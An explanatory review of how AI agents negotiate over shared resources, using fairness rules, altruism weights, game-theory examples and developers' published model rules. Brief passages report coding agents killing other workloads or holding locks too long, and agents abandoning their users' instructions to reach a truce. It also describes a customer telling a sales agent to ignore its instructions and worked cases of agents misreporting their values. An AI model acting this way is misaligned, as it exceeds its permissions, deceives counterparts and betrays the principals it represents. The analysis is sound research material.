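# How cooperative AI agents should be when they compete for shared resources

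## Agents that need the same resource

AI agents increasingly work on the same computers, in the same code and in the same markets, and they often need the same limited resource at once. Suppose three software agents share a machine that runs one job at a time and is free from noon until eight in the evening. A testing agent needs two hours to check new code and plans to start at noon. A reporting agent needs three hours to compile sales figures and also plans to start at noon. A backup agent needs two hours to copy files and plans to start at one. The jobs take seven hours in total and the machine is free for eight, so all three fit, but not at the times the agents first chose. This is a shared-resource conflict, a situation in which agents' plans for a limited resource cannot all go ahead. For more than two decades, researchers have studied how far an agent in such a conflict should give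 way, and whether the most accommodating agent gets the best results for itself and for the group.

An agent here is software that pursues a goal by choosing and taking actions without a person approving each step. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that the border between an agent and an ordinary AI system is not always clear. They use "principal" for the person, group or other entity that an agent acts for. Saying that an agent "wants" the noon slot means only that its objective ranks outcomes with that slot above outcomes without it.

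Conflicts like the one over the machine are common. When several language-model agents run on one computer, their commands compete for memory, processor time and disk access. *ToolSched* (2026) presents a scheduler that staggers the commands to reduce this contention. *SCARCE* (Kumar, Abebe and colleagues, 2026) cites coding agents that held locks (exclusive claims on a shared item) for too long, or killed another workload to free a resource. A central scheduler can settle many such conflicts by itself. But *Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources* (Poudel, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2026) points out that classical schemes of this kind often assume a coordinator that knows every agent's objectives. When different parties build the agents and keep their aims private, that assumption fails and the agents have to negotiate.

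*Towards Argumentation as Distributed Constraint Satisfaction* (Jung and Tambe, 2001) defines negotiation as a process in which agents reach a mutually acceptable agreement by sending each other proposals. The testing agent might propose that it run first, the reporting agent second and the backup agent last. The reporting agent might reject this and send a counter-proposal in which it runs first, explaining that the figures are due at three. The negotiation ends in an agreement if every agent accepts a schedule, or in an impasse if time runs out first. In the simulated freight market in *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, 2026), a shipper and a carrier have twelve turns in total to agree on a price, and they reach an impasse if they don't.

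Kumar and colleagues built a more detailed version of the machine example. Their coding agents each have their own programming tasks and a private deadline, and all need time on one machine to run and test their programs. In every round, each agent states the place it wants in the queue, the length of its slot and a bid in credits. It may then exchange private messages with a rival. Finally, the agents vote on the order, and a scheduler turns the votes into slots.

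### Common interest and mixed motives

Whether the testing agent should give way depends first on what the three agents want. Suppose one company runs all of them, and each wants all three jobs finished by eight, in any order. This is a common-interest setting, in which all agents want the same overall result and differ only in what they know or can do. Hammond and colleagues think such settings are most likely when a single principal deploys several agents on a joint task. They also warn that two agents that want the same prize do not share an interest if only one can have it. The same is true of three agents that each want the noon slot for themselves.

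Suppose three customers rent time on the machine and each wants its own job done early. This is a mixed-motive setting, because all three gain from some agreement, since an idle machine helps nobody, but they disagree about who gets which hours. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) places such cases in the broad middle of a range from pure common interest to pure conflict, where any gain for one side is a loss for the other and cooperation is impossible. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026), a platform for training agents in mixed-motive settings, represents the balance of cooperation and competition as a continuous parameter.

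Agents can have conflicting interests even when they have the same owner. Poudel and colleagues describe two applications that control the same batteries on an electricity network. One minimises cost by discharging the batteries when grid power is expensive, while the other charges them to protect reserves. Even if a single utility runs both, an agent that negotiates for either application could end up with a worse result for it. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) gives a similar example from football, where teammates all want to win but have mixed motives once each also wants to score.

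The instruction "be cooperative" means different things in these settings. When the agents have a common interest, it means helping the group find a workable plan. The testing agent should state its constraints truthfully and pick hours that make the rest of the schedule easy to work out. If the agents can talk, Hammond and colleagues note, one of them can announce what it will do and the others can plan around it, because the leader has no reason to lie and the followers have no reason to deviate. No agent makes a sacrifice, since none has a separate result to lose. Giving way for its own sake can do harm. If all three agents leave the first two hours to the others, only six hours remain for seven hours of work.

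When the agents' interests partly conflict, an agent that follows the same instruction to "be cooperative" gives up some of its principal's interests. The testing agent can no longer rely on its partners to act in its interest, so it also has to consider that the reporting agent may have exaggerated its deadline. The instruction doesn't specify how much the agent may give up, or whose claims it may trust in deciding to do so.

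It also leaves open who is supposed to benefit. Dafoe and colleagues separate the perspective of an individual, who wants to reach its own goals among others, from that of a planner, who cares about the welfare of the whole population. The machine's owner might want the schedule with the highest total value, while a customer who sends an agent to negotiate might reasonably want it to look after that customer's job. The owner may therefore welcome more accommodating behaviour that the customer considers a failure.

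### Four meanings of cooperativeness

Researchers also measure different things under the name of cooperativeness. Jung and Tambe measure it by flexibility, the number of options that an agent's choice leaves open to its neighbours, meaning the agents whose choices constrain its own. For a choice *v*, one version of their measure is the sum

flexibility(*v*) = *c*(*v*, A₁) + *c*(*v*, A₂) + …

where *c*(*v*, A₁) is the number of neighbour A₁'s options that are compatible with *v*. If the testing agent runs from noon to two, the reporting agent can still start its three-hour job at any of four full hours, and the backup agent can start its two-hour job at any of five. That makes nine. If the testing agent runs from three to five, it cuts the evening in two, and the count falls to two plus four, or six.

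Agents can calculate this measure in different ways. In Jung and Tambe's example, one choice leaves two neighbours with 70 and 40 options, and another leaves them with 50 and 49. An agent that adds up the options prefers the first choice, but one that considers only the worse-off neighbour prefers the second.

Counting options does not measure their value. A second approach gives weight to the other agents' results. The altruism weight, α, ranges from 0 to 1 and is the share of an agent's objective given to the group's total result. The remaining share goes to the agent's own result.

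objective = (1 − α) × own result + α × group total

Suppose the principals value the finished jobs in points, the sales figures lose most of their value after three o'clock, and the backup runs from five to seven either way.

| Testing agent runs | Start times left to the others | Testing result | Reporting result | Backup result | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noon to two | 9 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 15 |
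| Three to five | 6 | 4 | 10 | 5 | 19 |

The testing agent scores 6 + 9α on its objective if it runs first and 4 + 15α if it waits, so it waits only if α is above one third. The two measures therefore give opposite results. A wholly selfish testing agent takes the noon slot and leaves its neighbours the most options, while an agent with α at one half gives up the slot and leaves them fewer. Using the group total also assumes that one principal's point is worth as much as another's, which the principals might dispute.

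In much of the negotiation literature, cooperativeness means how readily an agent concedes in a bargain. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026) gives a formula for a broker who starts with a low price and moves towards a target. After a fraction *t* of the available time, the broker has covered *t* to the power 1/β of that distance. With β at 0.4, the broker holds firm and has covered about 18 percent of the distance at half-time; with β at 3, it has covered about 79 percent. The broker walks away above a separate maximum price. A fixed schedule like this ignores the other side's behaviour. In *Towards a Quantitative Concession-Based Classification Method of Negotiation Strategies*, Baarslag, Hindriks and Jonker stress that willingness to concede depends in large part on the opponent, and they measure it against opponents of different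 types.

Conceding and caring about the other side's result can come apart. The testing agent may give up noon at once because its principal needs a firm schedule soon, with no regard for the sales figures. Kumar and colleagues distinguish a "welfare concession", such as yielding to a rival close to its deadline, from "goodwill banking", where an agent yields now to strengthen its hand in a later round. The queue looks the same after either one. An agent with a high α may, for its part, refuse to move because it judges its own job to be the most valuable to the group. (Poudel and colleagues call an agent's degree of compromise its "flexibility", which is closer to concession than to Jung and Tambe's count of options.)

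The remaining meaning of "cooperative" is friendly in manner. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, define warmth as acting friendly, sympathetic or sociable and showing empathy for other people's needs and positions. They score it separately from dominance, which is roughly how assertively a negotiator pushes its own interests. Vaccaro and Curhan (2026), in *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, treat the two as independent dimensions, so an agent can be high on both. The testing agent could write that it fully understands the pressure of the three o'clock deadline, wish the reporting agent luck, and keep the noon slot. Or it could write "Take noon, I'll run at three", which is curt but gives up everything in dispute. Vaccaro and Curhan's warmth includes concern for the counterpart, so it overlaps with giving weight to others' results, but a tone of concern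 is easy to produce. Kumar and colleagues give the example of an agent that has lost a bid and describes its unavoidable place in the queue as a concession.

### Three kinds of agent

How cooperative an agent is, in any of these senses, depends on how its makers produced its behaviour. In a hand-specified agent, a person wrote the decision rule, for example "start at the target price and make each concession smaller than the last". A researcher can inspect the rule, change one line and observe the effect. A learned agent gets its rule from training, either by imitating recorded decisions or by reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries actions and training strengthens those that earn reward. How cooperative it is depends on what the designers rewarded and which partners it met in training. A language-model agent is a learned agent built on a large language model and steered by written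 instructions. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, contrast the explicitly programmed beliefs, goals and plans of traditional agents with the behaviour of language-model agents, which comes from vast pre-trained knowledge that is hard to inspect. The instruction to such an agent may be just "be cooperative", and the model's training largely determines which of the four meanings it acts on.

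### What the studies can measure

Jung and Tambe found in simulations that the maximally cooperative strategy was not the best, even though all the agents shared a goal. Whether more cooperativeness helps may depend on the setting, on what cooperativeness means and on the measure of success, which differs between kinds of study.

Theorists can establish worst cases, usually by examining equilibria. In an equilibrium, no agent can do better by its own objective by changing only its own choice. An equilibrium can still be bad for everyone, as when each agent books more machine hours than it needs because the others do. A proof about equilibria covers every situation that fits its assumptions, including those nobody has thought to simulate, but it does not show how often the worst case occurs.

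Simulations of hand-specified agents are useful for studying how long agents take to agree. Jung and Tambe count the cycles of messages that the agents need to reach a solution. This measure is sensible when any solution will do, but it would not show whether a quick agreement produced a poor schedule. Training experiments usually measure reward, the numerical score that designers assign to outcomes, so their findings are only as good as the match between that score and what a principal would care about.

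Researchers who test language models in the laboratory can set how the other agents behave. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) describes scenarios with background players that follow set patterns, such as naive altruists, stubborn players and conditional cooperators, who cooperate if others do. The score is the proportion of agents that play jointly cooperative strategies. This score doesn't require comparing agents' welfare, but it works only where the designers know in advance which behaviour counts as cooperative.

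Tournament organisers count the deals struck and record what each was worth. Vaccaro and colleagues measure how much value an agent claims for itself, how much the two sides create together, what impression the agent leaves on its counterpart and how many turns they take to agree. An agent can do well on one measure and badly on another, and its ranking depends on which other agents entered.

Trials and observations of agents at work provide real incidents and can reveal behaviour that no experimenter thought to test for. One source is Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), which is about agents in shared codebases and markets. Such sources seldom allow a comparison, because when two deployed agents clash over a machine, there is usually no record of more accommodating agents in the same situation.

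## Theory: rules for dividing a resource fairly

The three jobs on the shared machine fitted into the day once the agents moved them. But when there is too little time for every job, some agent has to get less than it could use. An agent that wants to be fair then needs a way to rank the possible divisions. Economists rank them with a welfare function, a formula that combines everyone's utilities into a single number, and recommend the division with the highest number. A party's utility measures how good an outcome is for that party.

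### Four rules and ten hours

Two agents, A and B, have to divide ten hours on one machine. A gains 3 units of utility from each hour and B gains 1. If they fail to agree, both get zero. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) sets out four rules from the bargaining literature that could settle such a case. Below, *a* and *b* are the utilities of A and B under a proposed division, and *a*₀ and *b*₀ are their utilities if they fail to agree.

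The utilitarian rule is to make the total as large as possible:

sum of utilities = *a* + *b*

Each hour moved from B to A raises A's utility by 3 and lowers B's by 1, so the total is highest when A has all ten hours. The utilities are then (30, 0), with A's first.

The egalitarian rule looks only at the party that gains least, and makes that gain as large as possible:

smallest gain = the lower of (*a* − *a*₀) and (*b* − *b*₀)

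A needs a third as many hours as B to gain the same amount, so A gets 2.5 hours and B gets 7.5. Each then has a utility of 7.5, and any other division would leave one of them with less.

John Nash proposed in 1950 that the parties multiply their gains:

Nash product = (*a* − *a*₀) × (*b* − *b*₀)

If A has *h* hours, the product of the two agents' utilities is 3*h* × (10 − *h*). The product is 72 (18 × 4) when A gets six hours and reaches its maximum of 75 (15 × 5) when A gets five. The rule therefore gives each agent five hours, with utilities of (15, 5). Because the product is zero whenever either agent gains nothing, the rule always gives both agents some gain if an agreement that benefits both is possible.

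Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky's solution of 1975 compares each party's gain with the most it could have gained. Among the divisions that waste nothing, it selects the one for which

(*a* − *a*₀) / (*b* − *b*₀) = (*a*ₘₐₓ − *a*₀) / (*b*ₘₐₓ − *b*₀)

A could gain at most 30 and B at most 10, so A's gain has to be three times B's. Giving each agent five hours achieves this, because each then gets half of its maximum.

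The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules give the same division here only because both agents' gains rise steadily over all ten hours. If B's job can use no more than six hours, the Nash division stays at five each, since the limit only rules out divisions that give B more than six. But B's maximum gain has fallen from 10 to 6, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky division shifts to 6.25 hours for A and 3.75 for B, which is 62.5 percent of the maximum for each. Nash's rule has a property that Stastny and colleagues list as independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that the choice between two outcomes should not depend on a third. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule lacks this property, but either rule can be defended. In favor of Kalai and Smorodinsky's, an agent that could have used the whole machine arguably gives up more by accepting five hours than an agent that could have used only six.

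The four rules share two properties that Stastny and colleagues describe as relatively uncontroversial. Each recommends a Pareto-optimal outcome, meaning that no change could make one party better off without making another worse off. Each is also impartial, because swapping the two parties' names does not change how good the outcome is. An agent that follows any of the four is therefore not selfish, even though A's share can range from a quarter of the machine to all of it.

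### Units and honest reports

The calculation so far treats the values 3 and 1 as known. In practice, each agent has to report how much an hour is worth to its principal, and the principals may use different scales, such as dollars or a rating from one to ten. The table shows how many hours A gets under each rule when A reports its value per hour on a different scale and B still reports 1.

| Rule | A states 3 | A states 9 | A states ½ |
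|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of utilities | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Smallest gain | 2.5 | 1 | 6.7 |
| Nash product | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Tripling A's numbers triples every possible Nash product, so the same division still has the largest product. The Kalai–Smorodinsky division also stays the same, because A's gain and A's maximum gain both triple. The other two rules compare A's units directly with B's, so a change of scale can change the resulting division.

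This matters because an agent can also change the scale of its reported values dishonestly. Under the sum rule, B could get the entire machine by exaggerating its value to 4 units an hour. Under the smallest-gain rule, an agent can gain by understating its value. If A states half a unit an hour instead of 3, it gets 6.7 hours, which are actually worth 20 units to it, compared with the 7.5 units it would get by reporting honestly. An agent that aims only for the best result for its principal would have a reason to misreport under either rule.

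The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules remove the reward for this lie, but not for others. Under the Nash rule, B could falsely claim that it would get 4 units from another machine if there were no agreement. The Nash product would then be 3*h* × (6 − *h*), which is highest when A has three hours, so B's share would rise from five hours to seven. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, an agent that can use only six hours could say that it needs ten and get five instead of 3.75. Stastny and colleagues assume that each agent knows the other's rewards, but acknowledge that this may be unrealistic because getting parties to disclose their preferences honestly is known to be difficult.

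Ignoring the scale can also lower the total. If one company owns both jobs and every unit is a dollar of profit, dividing the machine equally earns $20, while the sum rule would earn $30. Economists usually justify ignoring scale by arguing that nobody can compare one person's utility with another's, a comparison the sum rule assumes is possible. A single owner can reasonably use the sum because both jobs are measured in the same unit. Two customers with private scales have no common unit, and putting an altruism weight on the group's total doesn't create one.

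Payments between the principals would remove much of the conflict in this example. A could take all ten hours, produce 30 units and pay B 15 of them. If money measures both parties' utility, the smallest-gain, Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules all give each party 15 units, and the sum rule permits any split. But the agents would need truthful reports of how much each principal values the hours to calculate the payment, and the principals' permission to make it.

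### Fair agents that cannot agree

Without payments, two well-meaning agents can easily reach an impasse. Suppose A's agent follows the sum rule and B's agent follows the smallest-gain rule. A's agent claims ten hours for A and B's agent claims 7.5 for B, a total of 17.5 hours in a ten-hour day. Neither agent is greedy, since A's agent would give B the whole machine if B's job were the more productive one, and B's agent would ask for only 2.5 hours in A's place. Yet if both insist, both principals get zero. A would do better to accept B's rule, which gives it 7.5 units. B loses nothing by refusing A's rule, which also leaves it with zero.

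If the agents exchange rules, the problem reverses. A's agent now asks for 2.5 hours and B's agent asks for none, so 7.5 hours remain unclaimed even though each agent has been as considerate as its rule requires.

Stastny and colleagues call the underlying problem normative disagreement. In their scenario, two principals, such as two companies, train their agents separately and deploy them in the same environment without coordinating first. If the companies trained the agents on inconsistent welfare functions, the agents can fail to cooperate even though each aims for an outcome that can be defended as fair.

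Stastny and colleagues define a coordination problem as a game with several Pareto-optimal equilibria, where the players do badly unless they settle on the same one. Their small examples are versions of Bach or Stravinsky, a game in which two people want to attend a concert together and get nothing if they go to different ones.

| Class of game | Both choose Bach | Both choose Stravinsky | What fair rules recommend |
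|---|---|---|---|
| Pure coordination | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | Either concert |
| Symmetric bargaining problem | (3, 2) | (2, 3) | A fair coin toss |
| Asymmetric bargaining problem | (4, 1) | (2, 2) | Depends on the rule |

Pure coordination is a common-interest setting, so the players only need to match. The bargaining problems are mixed-motive, because the players prefer different equilibria. If the game is symmetric, meaning that (*b*, *a*) is attainable whenever (*a*, *b*) is, tossing a coin that both players can see gives each an expected result of 2.5. Every impartial welfare function recommends that coin toss. If the game is asymmetric, the rules recommend different results. The sum is higher at Bach (5 against 4), but the smallest gain is higher at Stravinsky (2 against 1). A coin toss between the two has the highest Nash product, with expected results of (3, 1.5). The ten-hour example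 is also asymmetric, since A can get 30 units and B cannot.

Welfare functions are still useful in asymmetric games because they rule out some claims. Stastny and colleagues describe a game with equilibria at (15, 10) and (1, 11). The second player prefers (1, 11), but that outcome has a lower total, is more unequal and leaves the worse-off player with less, so no impartial welfare function supports it. An agent that insists on (1, 11) therefore can't defend its demand as a different view of fairness.

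Much of the earlier work on learning agents, according to Stastny and colleagues, concerned social dilemmas such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player is tempted to exploit the other but it is obvious which behaviour counts as cooperation. They tested whether algorithms that succeed in such games also succeed in bargaining problems. The social dilemmas they used were the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and a game in which two players collect coins on a grid. For bargaining, they used the repeated asymmetric concert game and an asymmetric version of the coin game. In that version, the players can take some coins only together, which benefits one of them more, and only the player of the same colour can take the others. The total payoff is highest if the players always take the joint coins, but a rule that also values equality lets the player who benefits less take one of its own coins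 from time to time.

The experimenters used two kinds of learning algorithm. One, a version of tit-for-tat, learns a cooperative policy that maximises a chosen welfare function and a second policy that punishes the partner, which it uses when it detects that the partner is not cooperating. The other, LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), has no explicit welfare function. Each learner accounts for how its own changes will affect what the other learns. After training, the experimenters tested pairs of agents that had learned together and pairs that had learned separately. They scored each pair from 0, for a failure to cooperate, to 1, for the best possible result under at least one of the welfare functions in the experiment, so agents lost no points merely for following one fair rule instead of another.

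In the social dilemmas, separately trained agents usually cooperated. In the bargaining problems, their scores fell slightly when both had the same welfare function and steeply when they had different ones. In the modified coin game, a tit-for-tat agent that maximised the sum scored 0.82 with a separately trained partner that did the same. It scored only 0.12 with a partner whose welfare function was the sum minus a penalty for inequality, because it classified some of the partner's moves to reduce inequality as defection and punished them.

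The damage depended on which agent held which rule. When the agent in the same seat accepted the inequality-averse rule, every pairing scored at least 0.85, even when its partner accepted only the sum. A plausible reason is that, as in the ten-hour example, the two rules conflict only if each agent holds the rule that favours its own side.

LOLA agents from separate training runs failed together in the repeated concert game because the runs had settled on different Pareto-optimal outcomes, although nobody had given the agents different norms. Two developers could therefore produce incompatible agents without making any decision about fairness.

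### Agents that accept several rules

Stastny and colleagues' remedy was to give the tit-for-tat algorithm a set of welfare functions instead of one, so that the agent could follow more than one fairness rule. The agent starts with one rule. If its partner appears to be following a different fair rule, the agent draws again from its set, and it punishes only what it still judges to be defection. In the repeated concert game, these agents failed to coordinate only when their sets had no rule in common. In the modified coin game, the agent that accepted only the sum scored 0.69, up from 0.12, once its partner accepted both the sum and the inequality-averse rule.

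In the ten-hour example, A's agent could accept both the sum rule and the smallest-gain rule. If B's agent insisted on the smallest-gain rule, A's agent would settle for 2.5 hours. A would then get 7.5 units instead of none, and B would gain too. Accepting an additional rule in this way leaves neither side worse off than an impasse would.

Accepting either rule leaves an agent open to exploitation. A flexible agent always ends up with a stubborn partner's preferred rule, so a principal who expects flexible partners has a reason to build a stubborn agent. If everyone follows that reasoning, the impasses return. Stastny and colleagues argue that no design avoids this trade-off entirely. Because each fair outcome is an equilibrium, an agent that insists on its own rule when its partner insists on a different one cannot do better than by conforming. In the asymmetric concert game, a first player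 who insists on Bach against a partner who insists on Stravinsky can get at most 2, and the partner at most 1. A policy that does better than this against many kinds of partner is no longer in equilibrium, so somebody can exploit it.

They also prove that fair-minded agents can do very badly. If each agent follows its own fairness rule and punishes any departure from it as harshly as possible, then under certain conditions they punish each other indefinitely. From then on, each gets no more than it could against an opponent trying to hurt it as much as possible.

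These results come from two-player games with a short list of welfare functions supplied by the experimenters, so they don't show how often real agents hold incompatible norms. Stastny and colleagues suggested that future agents might deliberate together about which principles to use. Language-model agents can now do this, and Kumar and colleagues' coding agents already settle their queue by vote. A vote can produce an order even if the agents disagree about what is fair, as long as they accept the voting procedure. They may disagree about that too, which Stastny and colleagues would call a disagreement over higher-order norms, the norms for choosing between norms.

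### What belongs to the principal

So far we have treated A and B as if they owned the hours. When an agent acts for a principal, the hours belong to the principal. Someone who gives up her own afternoon on the machine is being generous, but an agent that does the same gives away its client's time. If B's agent applied the sum rule, it would give up all ten hours, and the only reason it could offer its principal is that the hours did more good elsewhere.

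Many concessions serve the principal. For example, accepting five hours is better for B than reaching no agreement. It is harder to judge an agent that concedes more than an agreement requires because the other side would benefit. Developers have published rules for their models that are relevant to this case.

*Claude's Constitution* describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants from its Claude models, and Anthropic uses it in training them. It distinguishes Claude's principals, whose instructions carry weight, from others whose interests Claude should only take into account. The principals are Anthropic, the operators who build products on Claude, and the users. Anthropic's example of a non-principal is an AI agent that negotiates against Claude for a different person. That agent may be another copy of Claude, so two agents are not partners just because they run on the same model.

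Anthropic writes that Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other party in a negotiation, "but without representing their interests in the negotiation". Claude should be courteous to other agents that are courteous in return, but it doesn't have to follow their instructions and may treat them with suspicion if they act with ill intent. Since Anthropic ranks ethical conduct above helpfulness to users, Claude should not lie or do inappropriate harm to win its user a larger share. Within those limits, Claude is an advocate for its user rather than a neutral judge, which would count against applying a welfare function to both sides and accepting whatever share results.

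How hard the advocate should press remains a matter of judgement, since an agent can be considerate to B whether it asks for five hours or eight. Anthropic generally prefers judgement to fixed rules. In *Claude new constitution*, its January 2026 announcement of Claude's constitution, it explains that rules can work badly in situations nobody anticipated. But when two agents bargain, they may judge differently even if both have good judgement, which puts them in the position that Stastny and colleagues describe.

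OpenAI relies more on explicit rules. Its *Model Spec* (October 2025 version) told its models to consider the plausible preferences of third parties when interpreting an instruction. But it also prohibited them from pursuing any goal that their instructions don't entail, and from acting directly to benefit humanity unless explicitly told to. On this reading, A's agent can consider B's interests when working out what its user meant, since most people would not want a colleague's job ruined to save a few minutes. But the agent may not give up A's hours to pursue B's interests as a separate objective.

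OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives a reason for this restraint. If OpenAI trained models to choose which instructions to obey according to its own view of what is good for society, it would be deciding moral questions for a great many people. Building a welfare function into every agent would raise a similar objection, because OpenAI would have to choose whether agents maximize the sum of gains, the smallest gain or some other measure, on behalf of users who disagree about that choice.

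OpenAI revised the *Model Spec* on 29 October 2026 and organised it around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi considers the new version similar to the old in philosophy and practice, and quotes OpenAI's warning that a model should not treat its prediction of what a user might eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. This warning limits how generous an agent can be on its user's behalf. If A's agent believes that A, on reflection, would be glad to let B go first, it can suggest this to A, but it may not act as though A had agreed.

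The user can agree in advance to what an agent may give up. OpenAI requires an agent to work within a scope of autonomy, an agreement with the user on what it may do, what it may spend and when it has to ask. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes an example from the 2026 version, in which the model proposes a budget of 4,000 dollars and a limit of 24 hours before booking a business trip to London. It may not exceed the agreed limits even if doing so would serve the user. On the shared machine, a user could authorise an agent to give up two hours if a rival has an urgent deadline, and the agent would have to ask again before giving up a third. Similarly, Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* notes that if an agent finds its company is overspending on software, the company would probably want a person to approve before the agent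 starts cancelling subscriptions.

A polite or forceful request from the other side does not replace such permission. In one example in the 2025 *Model Spec*, a car dealer's sales agent may offer certain deals, and a customer orders it to ignore its instructions and sell a car for one dollar. OpenAI wants the agent to refuse. The rule would also prevent agents from making a truce by abandoning their users' instructions, as some agents at work have done.

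Honesty towards the other side limits what an agent may do for its principal. Clubic reports another example from the 2026 version, in which a user asks the model to get a 150-dollar airline change fee waived by any means. The airline makes exceptions only for bereaved passengers, but the model may not invent a death in the family. It has to admit that it failed and ask whether the user will pay. Under this rule, an agent also could not triple its stated need for machine time. If every agent in a negotiation obeyed it, the sum and smallest-gain rules would be much less vulnerable to the problem shown in the rescaling table. But agents from other developers may have no such rule, and CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI acknowledges its current models don't fully reflect the document.

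An honest agent may also have to withhold private information. Clubic explains that when the model writes to a user's colleagues about changing a restaurant, it should mention dietary restrictions but not the pregnancy the user disclosed in another conversation. In a negotiation over machine time, the reason for a deadline may be just as private. The other agent then has to accept an unexplained claim or discount it, and neither agent can calculate a fair division with much confidence.

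Users can switch off part of a model's consideration for outsiders. Under the 2025 version, models were supposed to prefer actions that disrupt users and non-users as little as possible, and no user could override the principle on side effects behind this rule. The revision made control of side effects a user-level principle, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), and users can explicitly override principles at that level. thezvi regrets the change but cites an assessment by Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do.

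Under both companies' rules, an agent should bargain for its principal, not lie to the other side, and let the person who would lose out decide whether to be generous. Following these rules doesn't guarantee a deal. If A's user has told it to accept no less than eight hours and B's user has told it to accept no less than four, the agents cannot divide a ten-hour day without disobeying a user. They have to go back to their users, who may also disagree about what is fair.

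## Theory: how much weight on others improves the outcome

Even when a group has agreed to aim for the highest total result, each agent's designer has to decide how much weight the agent should give that total relative to its own result. Game theorists have found that putting more weight on the total improves it in some situations but not in others.

They usually work with costs, such as delay, which agents try to keep low. If *C*ᵢ is the cost to agent *i* and *C* is the total cost to all agents, the altruistic objective introduced earlier becomes a cost to minimise:

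*C*ᵢᵅ = (1 − α) *C*ᵢ + α*C*

Since the total includes the agent's own cost, this is the same as minimising its own cost plus α times everyone else's. At α = ½, an agent accepts an extra minute of delay if the others save more than two minutes in total. At α = 1, it weighs everyone's minutes equally, including its own. Other papers use different scales, so their values need converting before they can be compared.

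### A threshold for cooperation

Suppose two agents, A and B, share a machine, and each can either limit its use or take as much as it can. The table shows the points each agent gets, with A's first.

| | B limits its use | B takes all it can |
|---|---|---|
| A limits its use | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A takes all it can | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. A selfish agent gets more by taking all it can, whatever the other does, so two selfish agents end up with 1 point each when they could have had 2.

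If both agents have an altruism weight α, each maximizes its own points plus α times the other's. When B limits its use, A's objective is 2 + 2α if A does the same, because each then gets 2 points, and 3 if A takes all it can. Limiting use is at least as good for A once α reaches ½, so both agents limiting their use becomes an equilibrium at that weight. Above ½, limiting use is the better choice whatever the other agent does.

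Apt and Schäfer generalise this calculation in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (2011). The selfishness level of a game is the smallest weight on the group's total at which some outcome with the highest total is an equilibrium. On their scale the level of this prisoner's dilemma is 1, which corresponds to α = ½ here. To find the level, they look at every way in which an agent could benefit by departing from the best outcome, and compare its gain with the group's loss. On the scale used here, the weight that deters a departure is

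threshold = agent's gain / (agent's gain + group's loss)

and α has to be as high as the largest of these thresholds. In the earlier example of three jobs on one machine, the testing agent gained 2 points by running at noon and the group lost 4. The threshold is 2/6, which is the one third found there.

A larger group can lower or raise the threshold. In Apt and Schäfer's version of the prisoner's dilemma for *n* agents, an agent that cooperates loses *c* and gives *b* to each of the others, and the threshold is *c*/(*b*(*n* − 1)). If *c* is 1 and *b* is 2, the threshold is 1/2 for two agents but only 1/20 for eleven, because each act of cooperation helps more agents. In a public goods game, agents pay into a pool that doubles in value, and everyone receives an equal share. Here the threshold rises from 1/3 with four agents to almost 1/2 with a hundred, because each contributor in a larger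 group gets back a smaller share of what its payment produced.

For the tragedy of the commons, in which agents overuse a shared resource, Apt and Schäfer find an infinite selfishness level, so no α below 1 is enough. Suppose two agents each choose what fraction of a machine's capacity to use. A heavier load slows every job, so each unit of use is worth 1 minus the total fraction in use. The best outcome is for each agent to use 0.25. If one uses 0.26 instead, it gains 0.0024 and the group loses only 0.0001, so the threshold is 0.96. If it uses 0.251, the threshold is 0.996. For any α below 1, some small enough excess is worth taking.

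The selfishness level is the weight needed to reach the best outcome exactly, but a much lower weight may achieve nearly all of the improvement. In the example, selfish agents each use a third of the capacity and reach 89 percent of the best possible total, while agents with α at ½ reach 98 percent.

### Who goes first

A game can have a selfishness level of zero and still be hard to play well. In the symmetric concert game described earlier, even selfish players have two equilibria with the highest total payoff, and caring more about each other does not help them choose between them.

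Suppose two delivery robots meet at opposite ends of a passage wide enough for only one. Each can go or yield, and they choose at the same time.

| | B goes | B yields |
|---|---|---|
| A goes | −2, −2 | 3, 1 |
| A yields | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |

The best total is 4, when one robot goes and the other yields. But if the robots run the same software and nothing distinguishes their positions, they will follow the same rule, so the best they can do is choose at random with the same probabilities. In equilibrium, each robot goes with a probability that makes the other indifferent between going and yielding. This probability is 1/2 for selfish robots and 1/3 for full altruists, who count only the total.

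| | One passes | Both wait | Both go | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish robots | 50% | 25% | 25% | 1 |
| Full altruists | 44% | 44% | 11% | 1.33 |
| A rule names who goes first | 100% | 0% | 0% | 4 |

The altruists collide less often than the selfish pair, which raises the expected total from 1 to 4/3. But they also both wait more often, and they get a robot through the passage less often. Two robots that choose independently, with the same probabilities as each other, cannot expect a total higher than 4/3.

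A convention, such as letting the northbound robot go first, raises the total to 4. Even selfish robots would follow it, because the robot that has to yield gets 1 point by yielding and would lose 2 by going. In this example, a rule about who goes first helps far more than any amount of altruism. An announcement from one robot would have the same effect if the other heard it in time.

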